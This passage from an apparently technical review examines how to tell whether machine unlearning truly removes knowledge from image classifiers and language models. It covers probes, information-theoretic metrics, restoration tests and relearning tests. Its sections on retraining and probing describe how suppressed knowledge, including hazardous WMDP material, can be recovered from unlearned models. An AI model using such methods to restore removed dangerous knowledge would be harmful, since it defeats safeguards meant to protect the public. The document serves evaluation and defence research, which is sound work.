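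Xun also tracked the same gap during training in the Pythia models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the output scores started near chance, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and passed 0.9 only at the last stage, long after a probe could read the target variable. Across the models, the variable's prominence in the hidden states grew by a factor of up to 57, but steering did not become noticeably more effective. Even without suppression, then, the large model resembled the suppressed model in the invented-countries example for most of its training.

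## Telling suppressed answers from removed knowledge

Two unlearned models can give the same answers even though only one has lost the knowledge, like the suppressed and removed models in the invented countries example. Researchers have tried to tell such cases apart by measuring what the hidden states still contain, but traces of the unlearned material can appear there for reasons other than surviving knowledge.

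### Forgetting by changing only the last layer

A network can pass common tests of forgetting even when unlearning has changed only its output layer. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, using an image classifier that was meant to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They froze every layer except the last, which converts the final hidden state into one logit per class. They then trained that layer to imitate the original model's outputs with the forgotten class's logit set to minus infinity, which makes that class's probability zero.

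This took 6.2 seconds, while five established unlearning methods took roughly 30 to 60 times as long. The model stopped naming the forgotten class. A membership inference test uses a second classifier to try to tell from a model's outputs whether a picture was in the training data. On this test, the model's result was closer to that of a retrained reference model than any other method's. Its output probabilities were the second closest to the reference's. But the layers that process the picture were unchanged, so anyone with the weights could restore the class by replacing one small matrix.

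*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the weakness of such tests with existing unlearning methods. When these methods could change only the output layer, their accuracy on forgotten and retained classes was comparable to that of full unlearning.

Jeon and colleagues then gave several unlearned models a new, random output layer and trained only that layer, on 2% of the original data. Some of these models recognised the forgotten class more than 82% of the time, while the retrained reference reached 41% at most. The reference still scored far above zero because the 2% included pictures of the forgotten class, and features learned from other classes help to recognise it.

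### The Information Difference Index

To put a number on what the earlier layers retain, Jeon and colleagues give every picture a label $Y$, which is 1 if it belongs to the forgotten class and 0 otherwise. They estimate the mutual information between this label and the hidden state $Z_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$ as follows:

1. Freeze the model up to layer $\ell$.
2. Attach a decoder $f$ with the same design as the remaining layers, but with new random weights.
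3. Learn one vector $g(y)$ for each of the two labels.
4. Train $f$ and $g$ so that each picture's output matches the vector for its own label better than the vectors for the other labels in a batch of $K$ pictures.

The training maximises

$$\hat I = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{f(z_k)\cdot g(y_k)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(z_k)\cdot g(y_j)}}$$

This estimator, called InfoNCE, can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, but that limit matters little here because the label carries at most 1 bit. Since the decoder has a fixed design, the result is closer to usable information than to the full mutual information.

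The *Information Difference Index* compares the unlearned model ($u$) with the original ($o$) and a retrained reference ($r$), adding up the differences over the layers:

$$\text{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \big[I(Z_\ell^{u};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\big]}{\sum_\ell \big[I(Z_\ell^{o};Y)-I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\big]}$$

An index of 0 means that the model's layers together carry as much information about the label as the reference model's layers do, and an index of 1 means that they carry as much as the original model's. The model with only a new output layer scores 1 by construction.

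On CIFAR-10, eleven methods all reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 2% or less, yet their indices ranged from −0.349 to 1.014. SalUn, a popular method, scored 0.936. On the larger ImageNet dataset, one method had an index of 0.701 even though its membership inference score of 10.21 was close to the reference's 9.41.

A negative index means that the layers contain less information about the class than those of a model that never saw it, which suggests wider damage rather than better forgetting. Because the index sums over layers, errors can cancel. A model with 0.2 bits too many at one layer and 0.2 bits too few at another scores 0, although neither layer matches the reference, so the values for each layer should accompany the index. If no retrained reference exists, Jeon and colleagues suggest comparing with another unlearned model. An index of 0 then means only that the two models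 retain equal amounts of information about the class.

### Directions that the output layer ignores

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a language model's last hidden state could encode a fact that never appears in its answer. The output layer computes the logits $V = WR + b$, where $R$ is the hidden state and $W$ has one row for each token. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5.

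Suppose that moving the hidden state along some direction $v$ raises every logit equally. Information stored along $v$ then has no effect on the output. To allow for directions that come close to this, the paper defines

$$\Delta(v) = \min_\lambda\,\max_i\,\big|(Wv)_i-\lambda\big|$$

which is half the gap between the largest and the smallest change in the logits per unit moved. The direction is *ε-insensitive* if $\Delta(v)\le\varepsilon$.

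Let $S$ be the fact, $\mu_S$ the average position of the hidden state along $v$ for each value of the fact, $Z$ the next token, and $C$ the prompt with the answer so far. The theorem gives two bounds, in nats:

$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big)\qquad\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$, and $N$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. The theorem assumes that this noise is normal and that the noise, together with everything in the hidden state outside $v$, is independent of both the fact and the prompt. The fact must therefore appear only along $v$.

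The first bound holds because the position along $v$ is the signal $\mu_S$ plus independent noise, so the position carries more information about the fact when the signal's spread is wider relative to the noise. The second bound holds because changing the fact from $s$ to $s'$ changes each logit by at most $\varepsilon|\mu_s-\mu_{s'}|$, apart from a constant added to all logits, which doesn't affect the softmax. The KL divergence between the two softmax outputs is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2(\mu_s-\mu_{s'})^2/2$. Averaging this over pairs of values gives $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of $\mu_S$, and mutual information can't exceed the average KL divergence between pairs. The first bound depends on the layers that compute $R$ and the second on the output layer, so the output can carry no information about the fact while the hidden state carries a great deal.

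The theorem as stated has two problems, both because a language model computes its hidden state from the prompt. Once the prompt is fixed, there is no noise left, and the next token carries no further information about the fact, so $I(S;Z\mid C)$ is zero for every such model, including one that answers every question correctly. Treating the noise as variation between prompts and dropping $C$ from the second bound fixes both problems. The same proof then shows that $I(S;Z)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$.

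The other problem concerns facts with a limited number of possible answers, such as which of two towns is the capital. The entropy power of a discrete quantity is zero, so the first bound shows only that the information is at least zero, but we can calculate the information directly. Suppose the hidden state lies at +5 along $v$ when town A is right and at −5 when town B is, with noise of standard deviation 1. Reading the sign gives the wrong town less than once in a million cases, so the hidden state carries almost the full bit. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the repaired bound limits the output to 0.0025 nats, or about 0.004 bits. The main conclusion, that an output can reveal almost nothing about a fact that the hidden state identifies, therefore still holds.

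Whether trained output layers have such directions depends on the kind of model. An image classifier with ten classes and a hidden state of 512 numbers must have at least 502 independent directions that don't affect its logits. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) use these directions to construct a classifier whose outputs exactly match those of a retrained reference, although a linear probe can still detect a trace of the forgotten class.

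Language models usually have many more tokens in their vocabulary than numbers in their hidden state. Llama 2 7B, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. An exactly insensitive direction would have to change all 32,000 logits equally, and there may be no such direction. Nearly insensitive directions may exist, but Reisizadeh and colleagues do not measure $\Delta(v)$ in any trained model. The theorem therefore shows that this kind of suppression is possible, but it does not show that unlearning produces it. Measuring $\Delta(v)$ would take little compute. One could find the direction along which a probe reads the fact, multiply it by $W$, and check how unequally the logits change.

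### Decoders trained on unlearned language models

Reisizadeh and colleagues also looked for forgotten material with probes that generate text instead of choosing a label. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a copy of the model's output matrix to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested on the rest.

They applied these probes to three benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about invented authors, MUSE contains news articles and questions about them, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, here in biology. For one MUSE question, about the year a television presenter hosted a stag party, the right answer was 2005. Three unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the probe at layer 28 produced "2005" for all three.

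The paper shows the probes' scores for each layer only in a plot, but it gives numbers for the models' own answers. The table includes two related methods, NPO and SimNPO, which train a model to treat the forgotten answers as undesirable. Higher scores mean more of the forgotten material appears.

| Model | TOFU, one answer | TOFU, 64 answers | MUSE articles, one continuation | MUSE questions, one answer | MUSE, 64 answers |
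|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 13.9 | 47.1 | 92.0 |

Sampling 64 answers per question was enough to show that unlearning had failed for the questions, because the unlearned models leaked nearly as much as the original. The probes add the most for the news articles, which models unlearned with NPO had almost completely stopped reproducing. In the plotted results, probes on several layers still recovered a substantial part of the text.

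On WMDP, the probes and a multiple-choice test gave opposite results for RMU, a method that pushes the hidden states for forgotten text away from their usual values. RMU had the lowest accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions, at 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, and earlier linear probes had also found little in its hidden states. But when the probes could write free text, RMU leaked considerably more than the other two methods.

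Reisizadeh and colleagues did not probe any model that had never seen the facts. This comparison is important because the probe for Llama 2 7B has more than 100 million weights, so it could have learned part of the task itself, such as which names, years and phrases are common in the answers. TOFU would make the check easy, since its facts are about invented writers and a model trained without them is available. Without this check, the probe scores show how much a trained decoder can produce, but not how much of that comes from the unlearned model.

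The paper also proposes a method, PARS, which trains the model so that such probes fail. Its introduction reports perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 answers. The printed results are weaker: a score of 13.0 for single answers and a fall from 84.3 to 73.7 over 64. PARS also has a membership inference score of −104.6 on the forgotten text, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. The paper counts lower scores as better, but a model that had never seen the text would be unlikely to assign it such a low probability. An extreme score could therefore reveal which text the developer tried to remove.

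### Splitting information into lost and shared parts

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the hidden states of the original model, $B$, with those of the unlearned model, $U$, on the same text. Their label $Y$ records whether the text belonged to the data that the unlearning targeted. They divide the information about this label into parts:

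$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{lost}} + I_{\text{shared}}\qquad\qquad I(Y;U) = I_{\text{new}} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

The lost part is available only from the original model, and the paper calls it "unlearned knowledge". The shared part is available from either model, and the paper calls it "residual knowledge". The new part is available only from the unlearned model. (A further part, available only from both models together, does not appear in these equations.)

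Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so the audit defines the shared part separately. It trains one linear classifier on $B$ and another on $U$, with a penalty that forces the two to make the same prediction for every text. The shared information is the entropy of the label minus the average loss of the two classifiers. The classifiers can be accurate and agree only if both hidden states contain the information they use. For the invented countries, with the right town as the label, this measure would give 1 bit of shared information after suppression and none after removal.

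The table below gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of a model trained only on the retained data. The last column is the sum of the lost and shared parts.

| Method | Forget quality | Lost (bits) | Shared (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
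| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | not given | 0.002 | not given |

Goel and colleagues conclude that forget quality can be misleading, but their figures only partly support this. Forget quality and shared information rank the methods almost identically for Llama and identically for Qwen. The rankings clearly differ for Gemma, where RMU has the least shared information but only a middling forget quality.

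By the first equation, the lost and shared parts must add up to $I(Y;B)$, which depends only on the original model and should be the same in every row. Instead, the sum rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, which points to a problem with the estimates. This 0.26-bit range is larger than the difference in shared information between several of the methods.

The paper's justification for its probes contains another error. It cites a version of Fano's inequality, which relates a classifier's error rate to mutual information:

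$$P(\text{error}) \ge \frac{H(Y)-I(Y;Z)-\log 2}{\log 2}$$

With two labels, $H(Y)$ is at most $\log 2$, so the right-hand side is never above zero and the inequality gives no useful bound. The paper's inference that an accurate probe implies substantial information is still correct, as the two-answer bound in the previous section shows.

A more basic problem is that a membership label may not measure knowledge. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each invented country to decide whether the model should forget its capital. The original model learned all the countries in the same way, so its hidden states carry no information about the coin tosses, and $I(Y;B)$ is zero. The shared part must then be zero whatever the unlearning does, so the audit would find no residual knowledge even in an unchanged model.

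A classifier can also detect membership in the forgotten set from cues unrelated to the facts. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier on the original model gives a text about a forgotten author a 0.95 probability of belonging to the forgotten set, and a text about a retained author 0.09. The original model was trained on both authors, so the difference can't come from knowing one and not the other. The classifier may be using names or differences in style. The near-zero result for the retrained reference is also puzzling, because that model was trained on the retained authors but not the forgotten ones, which should make the two groups easier to tell apart.

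The results for RMU also show that a low value for shared membership information doesn't guarantee that the facts are gone. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, as in the larger one, Goel and colleagues found less shared information after RMU (0.08 bits) than after any other unlearning method. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues applied RMU to a Llama model of that size on TOFU, the unlearned model scored 96.7 over 64 answers, above the original model's 84.3. The two groups may have used different settings.

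The audit does seem to measure something relevant to recovery. Its shared-information score had a correlation of between 0.45 and 0.71 with the success of two attacks that restore forgotten answers, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard membership test. Goel and colleagues also used the classifiers to decide when a model should decline to answer. If they give a text probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of belonging to the forgotten set, the risk score is

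$$\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|)$$

Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 give a score of 0.82, while 0.95 and 0.17 give 0.12. Declining to answer questions with high scores raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. No weights changed, so the improvement came entirely from suppressing more answers.

### Traces that a model can't use

A probe may also find information that no longer influences the model's answers. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) study this in image classifiers that have learned a misleading shortcut. In one dataset, waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so a classifier learns to rely on the background. The goal of unlearning here is to break the link between background and bird.

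Probes suggest that the model represents the background about as well after treatment as before. Within each kind of bird, a linear probe identified the background with 85.0% accuracy in the untreated model and 84.6% on average after treatment. But a network given the whole image can represent the background without using it to classify the bird.

The *Association Restoration Test* checks for use. Within each class $c$, it finds the direction $u_c$ that separates the hidden states of pictures with different backgrounds. It then exaggerates each picture's position along that direction and passes the result to the model's own output layer:

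$$h' = h + \beta\,\big(u_c\cdot(h-\mu_c)\big)\,u_c$$

Here $h$ is the picture's hidden state and $\mu_c$ is the average hidden state for its class. The default $\beta=2$ triples the difference between them. If the shortcut still affects the output layer, the model should start making the old mistakes again. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost after this change in the worst-affected combination of class and background (or another misleading attribute, such as a person's gender in CelebA).

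| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on balanced data | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Three methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts | 7.1–9.2 | 23.7–26.8 | 10.8–11.4 |
| Four adapted unlearning methods | 12.8–28.2 | 28.9–47.8 | 21.0–45.8 |
| Random direction, average | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The random directions rule out a general disturbance of the hidden states as the explanation. Lu and Ji interpret the combined results as follows:

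| | Restoration has little effect | Restoration has a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fails | Probably deleted | Probe may have missed it |
| Probe succeeds | Readable, but disconnected from the output | Suppressed and restorable |

The test can understate a model's reliance on the shortcut when its accuracy is already low. The untreated waterbird model relies on the shortcut more than any other, but its worst-case accuracy fell by only 7.3 points because it started at 11.8%. The 35.9-point increase in shortcut-driven mistakes is a better measure of that reliance. Lu and Ji also acknowledge that a small effect rules out only this one linear change.

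A model's output layer can stop using a shortcut that remains in the hidden states. In one unlearned model, the restoration test reduced accuracy on SpuCoDogs from 70.6% to 34.4%, but after Lu and Ji retrained only the output layer on both ordinary and exaggerated hidden states, it reduced accuracy only from 79.2% to 74.8%. Such retraining is enough to correct a model's behaviour but not to remove a home address, which a different output layer could still recover. Nobody has yet applied the test to facts in language models, where the equivalent would be to exaggerate the direction that represents a fact and see whether the model's own output layer produces the old answer.

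A test for suppressed answers would need to check that the answer returns only where it is correct. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained them to stop reporting one feature. Restoring a single constant in the output layer raised the networks' score for detecting that feature from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing. Another change also increased the output, but the score fell to 0.159 because the networks now reported the feature more strongly when it was absent. Similarly, a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital after steering has recovered the fact only if it doesn't also give Canberra as the capital of Peru.

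In a further experiment, Samanta and colleagues let the compression layer change during the suppression training. Restoring the constant then had no effect, and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible decoders could still detect some of the information, so the failure of both restoration and the linear probe did not prove that the information had been removed.

### What a retrained reference still reveals

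Even a model retrained from scratch would fail a test that counted every trace of the removed knowledge as a failure. Gao and colleagues trained image classifiers without one class, then trained a linear probe on their hidden states using pictures from all the classes. They also assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average hidden state. The table gives accuracy on the class that the retrained reference model was never trained on and the other two models had unlearned.

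| Model | CIFAR-10, linear probe | CIFAR-10, nearest average | CIFAR-100, linear probe | CIFAR-100, nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained reference | 77.4% | 47.1% | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 52.0% | 67.2% | 41.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the linear probe was more accurate on the retrained reference, which had never learned the class, than on the original model, which had. SalUn appears to retain less than the reference when measured with the linear probe, but more when measured with the nearest average. A high probe score alone is therefore not evidence that unlearning failed, and whether a model appears to retain more than the reference can depend on the decoder.

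Yong and colleagues also probed a retrained model on CIFAR-10 and recovered the unseen class 45.1% of the time. Gao and colleagues reported 77.4% and Jeon and colleagues 41%, also for models that never saw the class. These differences presumably come from how each group trained its models and probes, so no single score is the right target for every unlearned model.

These results probably exaggerate how much a reference would reveal about an arbitrary fact. A photograph of an aeroplane shows the aeroplane, and features learned from other objects help a probe recognise it. But an invented country's name doesn't indicate which town is its capital, so a probe tested on new countries should do no better than chance if the model never learned the answer. Real facts fall between these two cases, since a name sometimes hints at the answer.

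Retrained models also differ from one another. Yong and colleagues trained ten reference models with different random seeds and measured how similar their hidden states were, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry. On pictures of the forgotten class, similarity between references ranged from 0.777 to 0.836. A model produced by the unlearning method SCRUB had a similarity of only 0.517 to the references, although a linear probe recovered the forgotten class from it 46.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as from the reference.

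The low similarity shows that SCRUB did not reproduce retraining, but it doesn't show that the model still knew the class. Another method had a similarity of 0.017 because it damaged the whole network, reducing accuracy on the retained classes to 27.6%. A general comparison of hidden states detects any difference, so a claim about retained knowledge also needs a measure specific to the fact in question.

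### A fair standard of removal

A fair standard is that the unlearned model should reveal no more about the target facts than models that never learned them. This leaves room for what a reader of the hidden states could infer anyway, and it doesn't require the unlearned model to match a reference in every respect. For a language model, a test could work as follows:

1. Use the content of the facts as the label, such as the right capital against a plausible wrong one, and not membership in the forgotten set.
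2. Train the same decoders, on the same facts, for the original model, the unlearned model and several references. Include linear probes, more flexible ones and probes that write text, at several layers.
3. Test them on facts that no decoder saw in training.
4. Confirm that the decoders succeed on the original model.
5. Compare the unlearned model with the range of results from the references. A result above the range is evidence of a remaining trace, and one far below it suggests damage or active avoidance.

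Researchers can test an unlearning method on invented facts without retraining several large models, because copies of the model that weren't trained on those facts can serve as references. Success on invented facts is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't establish that the method removed a particular person's address, which may have appeared many times and in different forms in the model's original training data.

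Like any test of removal, this one can show that removal failed but can't prove that it succeeded. A result just outside the range is weak evidence of failure, because with ten references, an eleventh model trained in the same way would score higher than all of them about one time in eleven by chance. When Yong and colleagues ran an additional retrained model through their six comparisons, it passed five, and the sixth was inconclusive.

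## Measuring how much training brings an answer back

A fact can remain in a model's weights without reaching its hidden states. Suppose unlearning has disrupted an early step, such as recognising which country a question is about. The later layers that store the capital then don't receive the right input, so a probe finds little, although a small repair could bring the answer back. To look for such facts, researchers use a *recovery test*, in which they briefly train the unlearned model on some of the target facts and check whether the ones they left out return.

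### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model trained on that history would have slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the date if the weights *after* unlearning would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation between training runs. In symbols,

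$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $\theta$ is the original weights, $U$ is the unlearning procedure and $Y$ is the answer. Nobody can train models on alternative histories of the world, so the recovery test is an indirect check:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and that nobody could guess from one another.
2. Divide them at random into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$.
3. Apply unlearning to both sets.
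4. Train the unlearned model on $T$.
5. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

If the facts are independent, training on $T$ can't teach the model the facts in $V$. But the unlearning was applied to both sets in the same way, so training that undoes suppression in $T$ may undo it in $V$ too.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts: the years of major twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU grouped into subjects with little overlap, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and random birth years for invented people. Llama 3 8B had learned the first three in its original training but had to be fine-tuned on the birth years. For each set, $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157.

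The three unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the target text while keeping it low on other text) and training on wrong answers. The unlearning used plain sentences, and the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The main results cover settings that reduced accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

The result is a *recovery rate*:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

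For the three sets that the model knew from its original training, the rate was above 88% with every method. The abstract describes this as 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but the formula uses the original model's accuracy after the same extra training. This comparison is fairer because the training also gives a model practice with the question format.

The rate doesn't correct for guessing, which gets about 25% of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned model 62%, the rate is 89%, but a model that only guessed would still have a rate of 36%. Counting only accuracy above 25%, the unlearned model's rate is 82%. Stronger unlearning did not prevent the recovery. Accuracy on the dates remained high after retraining even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

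On the invented birth years, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but this time the other two methods had rates below 35%, which is close to guessing if the original model scored near 100%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easier to reverse. They tested only one dataset of invented facts, but benchmarks such as TOFU also use invented facts, so an unlearning method may look more thorough on them than it would on facts from a model's original training.

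They also checked whether the test works on a model that certainly still has the facts, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with password-locked models. They taught a model birth years with the later half of its layers frozen, then applied unlearning with the earlier half frozen. Accuracy on the target birth years fell to 35%. Training on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%, about the same as on the birth years the model should have kept (82%). The test could still miss facts if a method suppressed each one in a different part of the model, because training on $T$ might then restore only the facts in $T$.

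### Why the other facts return

A model could become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact, but also by losing, for example, the meaning of "capital" or the habit of putting a name after "is". Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight changes for different sentences and found that unlearning this fact also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Training on a few capitals can then repair the shared parts, which restores the answers for the other capitals.

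Their method, CIR, filters each weight update to remove directions that are common to many texts. In 50 unlearning runs, they also found that later training could reverse little of the unlearning that happened before the loss on other text had risen by 0.1%, but most of the unlearning that happened after that.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the recovery test with CIR and their own method, MCU, which concentrates the unlearning on directions in which the hidden states vary little. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the dates of historical events. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of some of the model's components away from their original values.

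| Model | Dates, before training on $T$ | Dates, after training on $T$ | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

The earlier finding about RMU is still correct, but not all unlearning methods resist retraining poorly. The results also complicate the 0.1% threshold, because RMU with both additions raised the loss on Wikipedia text by about 10%, yet accuracy on the dates rose by only 2 points.

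A method can resist retraining without removing the facts. In the theory that Xiao and colleagues propose, the share of a change that retraining reverses depends on the variance $\sigma^2$ of the hidden states along its direction:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 t}$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. When training has reversed 95% of a change along a direction with a variance of 1, it has reversed only 3% along a direction with a variance of 0.01. The paper also argues that longer training would not reliably reconstruct these small components. But the test would then show only that this kind of training can't reach the facts, and another method might.

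### Whether the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a test of this kind may add the knowledge it appears to reveal. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions improved significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover.

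The model may have become better at multiple choice, or picked up patterns in how the benchmark's writers chose right and wrong answers. A simpler reason may be that the training and test sets shared many authors. The paper treats the questions as being about different people, but the question set has ten questions for each of 200 authors. Unless the researchers kept each author's questions in the same half of the split, many authors would have appeared in both training and test.

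The objection also applies to tests that search for a prompt instead of changing the weights. One such search produces a 100-token string that raises accuracy on a 1,300-question test to about 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that the string can hold about 1,500 bits and that the right answers amount to about 1,430. The string therefore has room for the answers, but the search used fewer than ten questions, so this doesn't show that it contains them. They also optimised a string on a model that had memorised the test, and that string raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The gain could come from leaked knowledge or just from a better prompt. Optimising another string on a model that had not memorised the test would help to distinguish the two.

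Deeb and Roger used the invented birth years to check whether training on $T$ teaches the answers in $V$. They took a model that had never learned any of these birth years and trained it on $T$. Its best accuracy on $V$ was 31.2%, about 6 points above guessing, and some of that gap may come from reporting the best of several training settings. But recovery was weakest on this dataset, and they couldn't run the same check on historical dates because they had no model that lacked those facts.

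The later results partly fill that gap. If training on $T$ taught a model the dates in $V$, it should have taught them to every unlearned model. But the last model in the table, which had nearly all of its general knowledge, reached only 30.9%. Assuming that both models could learn from $T$ equally well, teaching probably explains little of RMU's rise to 64.3%. Feng and colleagues also cite a case in which training on five questions from outside the target set raised an RMU model from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original's 64.4%. Five questions could hardly have taught it hundreds of unrelated answers.

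Several safeguards address the remaining explanations:

- *Keep the tested facts out of the training.* *BLADE* (2026) retrains on the forgotten material itself, so the result can't separate recovery from reteaching.
- *Give a reference model the same training.* *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models that store networks of linked facts, measures *excess recovery* relative to a retrained reference that receives exactly the same further training. That training includes none of the forgotten facts.
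- *Test general ability before and after.* In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one unlearned model regained 16.5 points on the target questions, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. The training had partly repaired a broken model.
- *Choose the training settings on separate data.* *When Forgotten Facts Return* picks the most revealing of 48 set-ups on one half of its data and then runs it again with new random seeds.

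With a reference, the corrected recovery is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{reference}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on $V$ after the same training on $T$. Accuracies of 62%, 70% and 31% for the unlearned, original and reference models give 79%. The obstacle is the cost of the reference. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) used a matched retrained model, and a test of how the facts return, for each of 45 combinations of model and random seed. This was feasible only because the models were small to medium in size.

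### How question format changes the result

A multiple-choice score can rise without the model becoming able to produce the answer. Feng and colleagues scored the same questions both by the probabilities of the option letters and by the average log-probability per token of each answer's text. After retraining, unlearned models regained the original model's accuracy only when scored by letter. The shortfall when scored by text was clearest for models unlearned with NPO. In the prompt search, accuracy was similarly higher by letter (53.9%) than when the model wrote its own answers (26.3%).

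The letter scores are still useful, because a model that picks the right letter far more often than a reference model with the same training must have some information about the answer, even if it can't write the answer out.

The format of the training text also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues found that a model usually needs fewer examples to recover when retraining uses the same format as unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, forgotten answers came back after training on questions with the same format about different people or things, but not after training on text about the same people or things in another format.

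*BLUR* (2025) found more recovery when the training text was closer in topic to the forgotten subject, although even the meaningless filler text "Lorem Ipsum" helped slightly. Texts on one topic often share phrasing, so the effects of topic and format may be hard to separate. In the recovery test, $T$ and $V$ share both, which should make recovery easier to detect.

Researchers can guard against a misleading format by testing several. Feng and colleagues recommend a table of results for every combination of formats. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports the worst case over direct, indirect and reversed questions. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that handle text and images, and found recoverable knowledge that the original question format did not reveal. This knowledge appeared on one of two benchmarks, after the researchers shuffled the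 answer options in training so that the models learned the content of the answers.

### Counting the bits that training adds

Feng and colleagues also want researchers to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add to the model. Excess description length (EDL) is one way to estimate that amount. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it through the following procedure:

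1. Give the model a question and record the surprisal of the right answer, called the label, *before* training on it.
2. Train the model on that question and label, then move to the next question.
3. Add up the surprisals of all $n$ labels.
4. Finish the training, which may include more passes over the same examples, and measure the final model's average surprisal on new questions of the same kind (the test loss).
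5. Subtract $n$ times the test loss from the sum.

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model's weights just before it trains on example $i$, and $\theta^*$ is the final weights.

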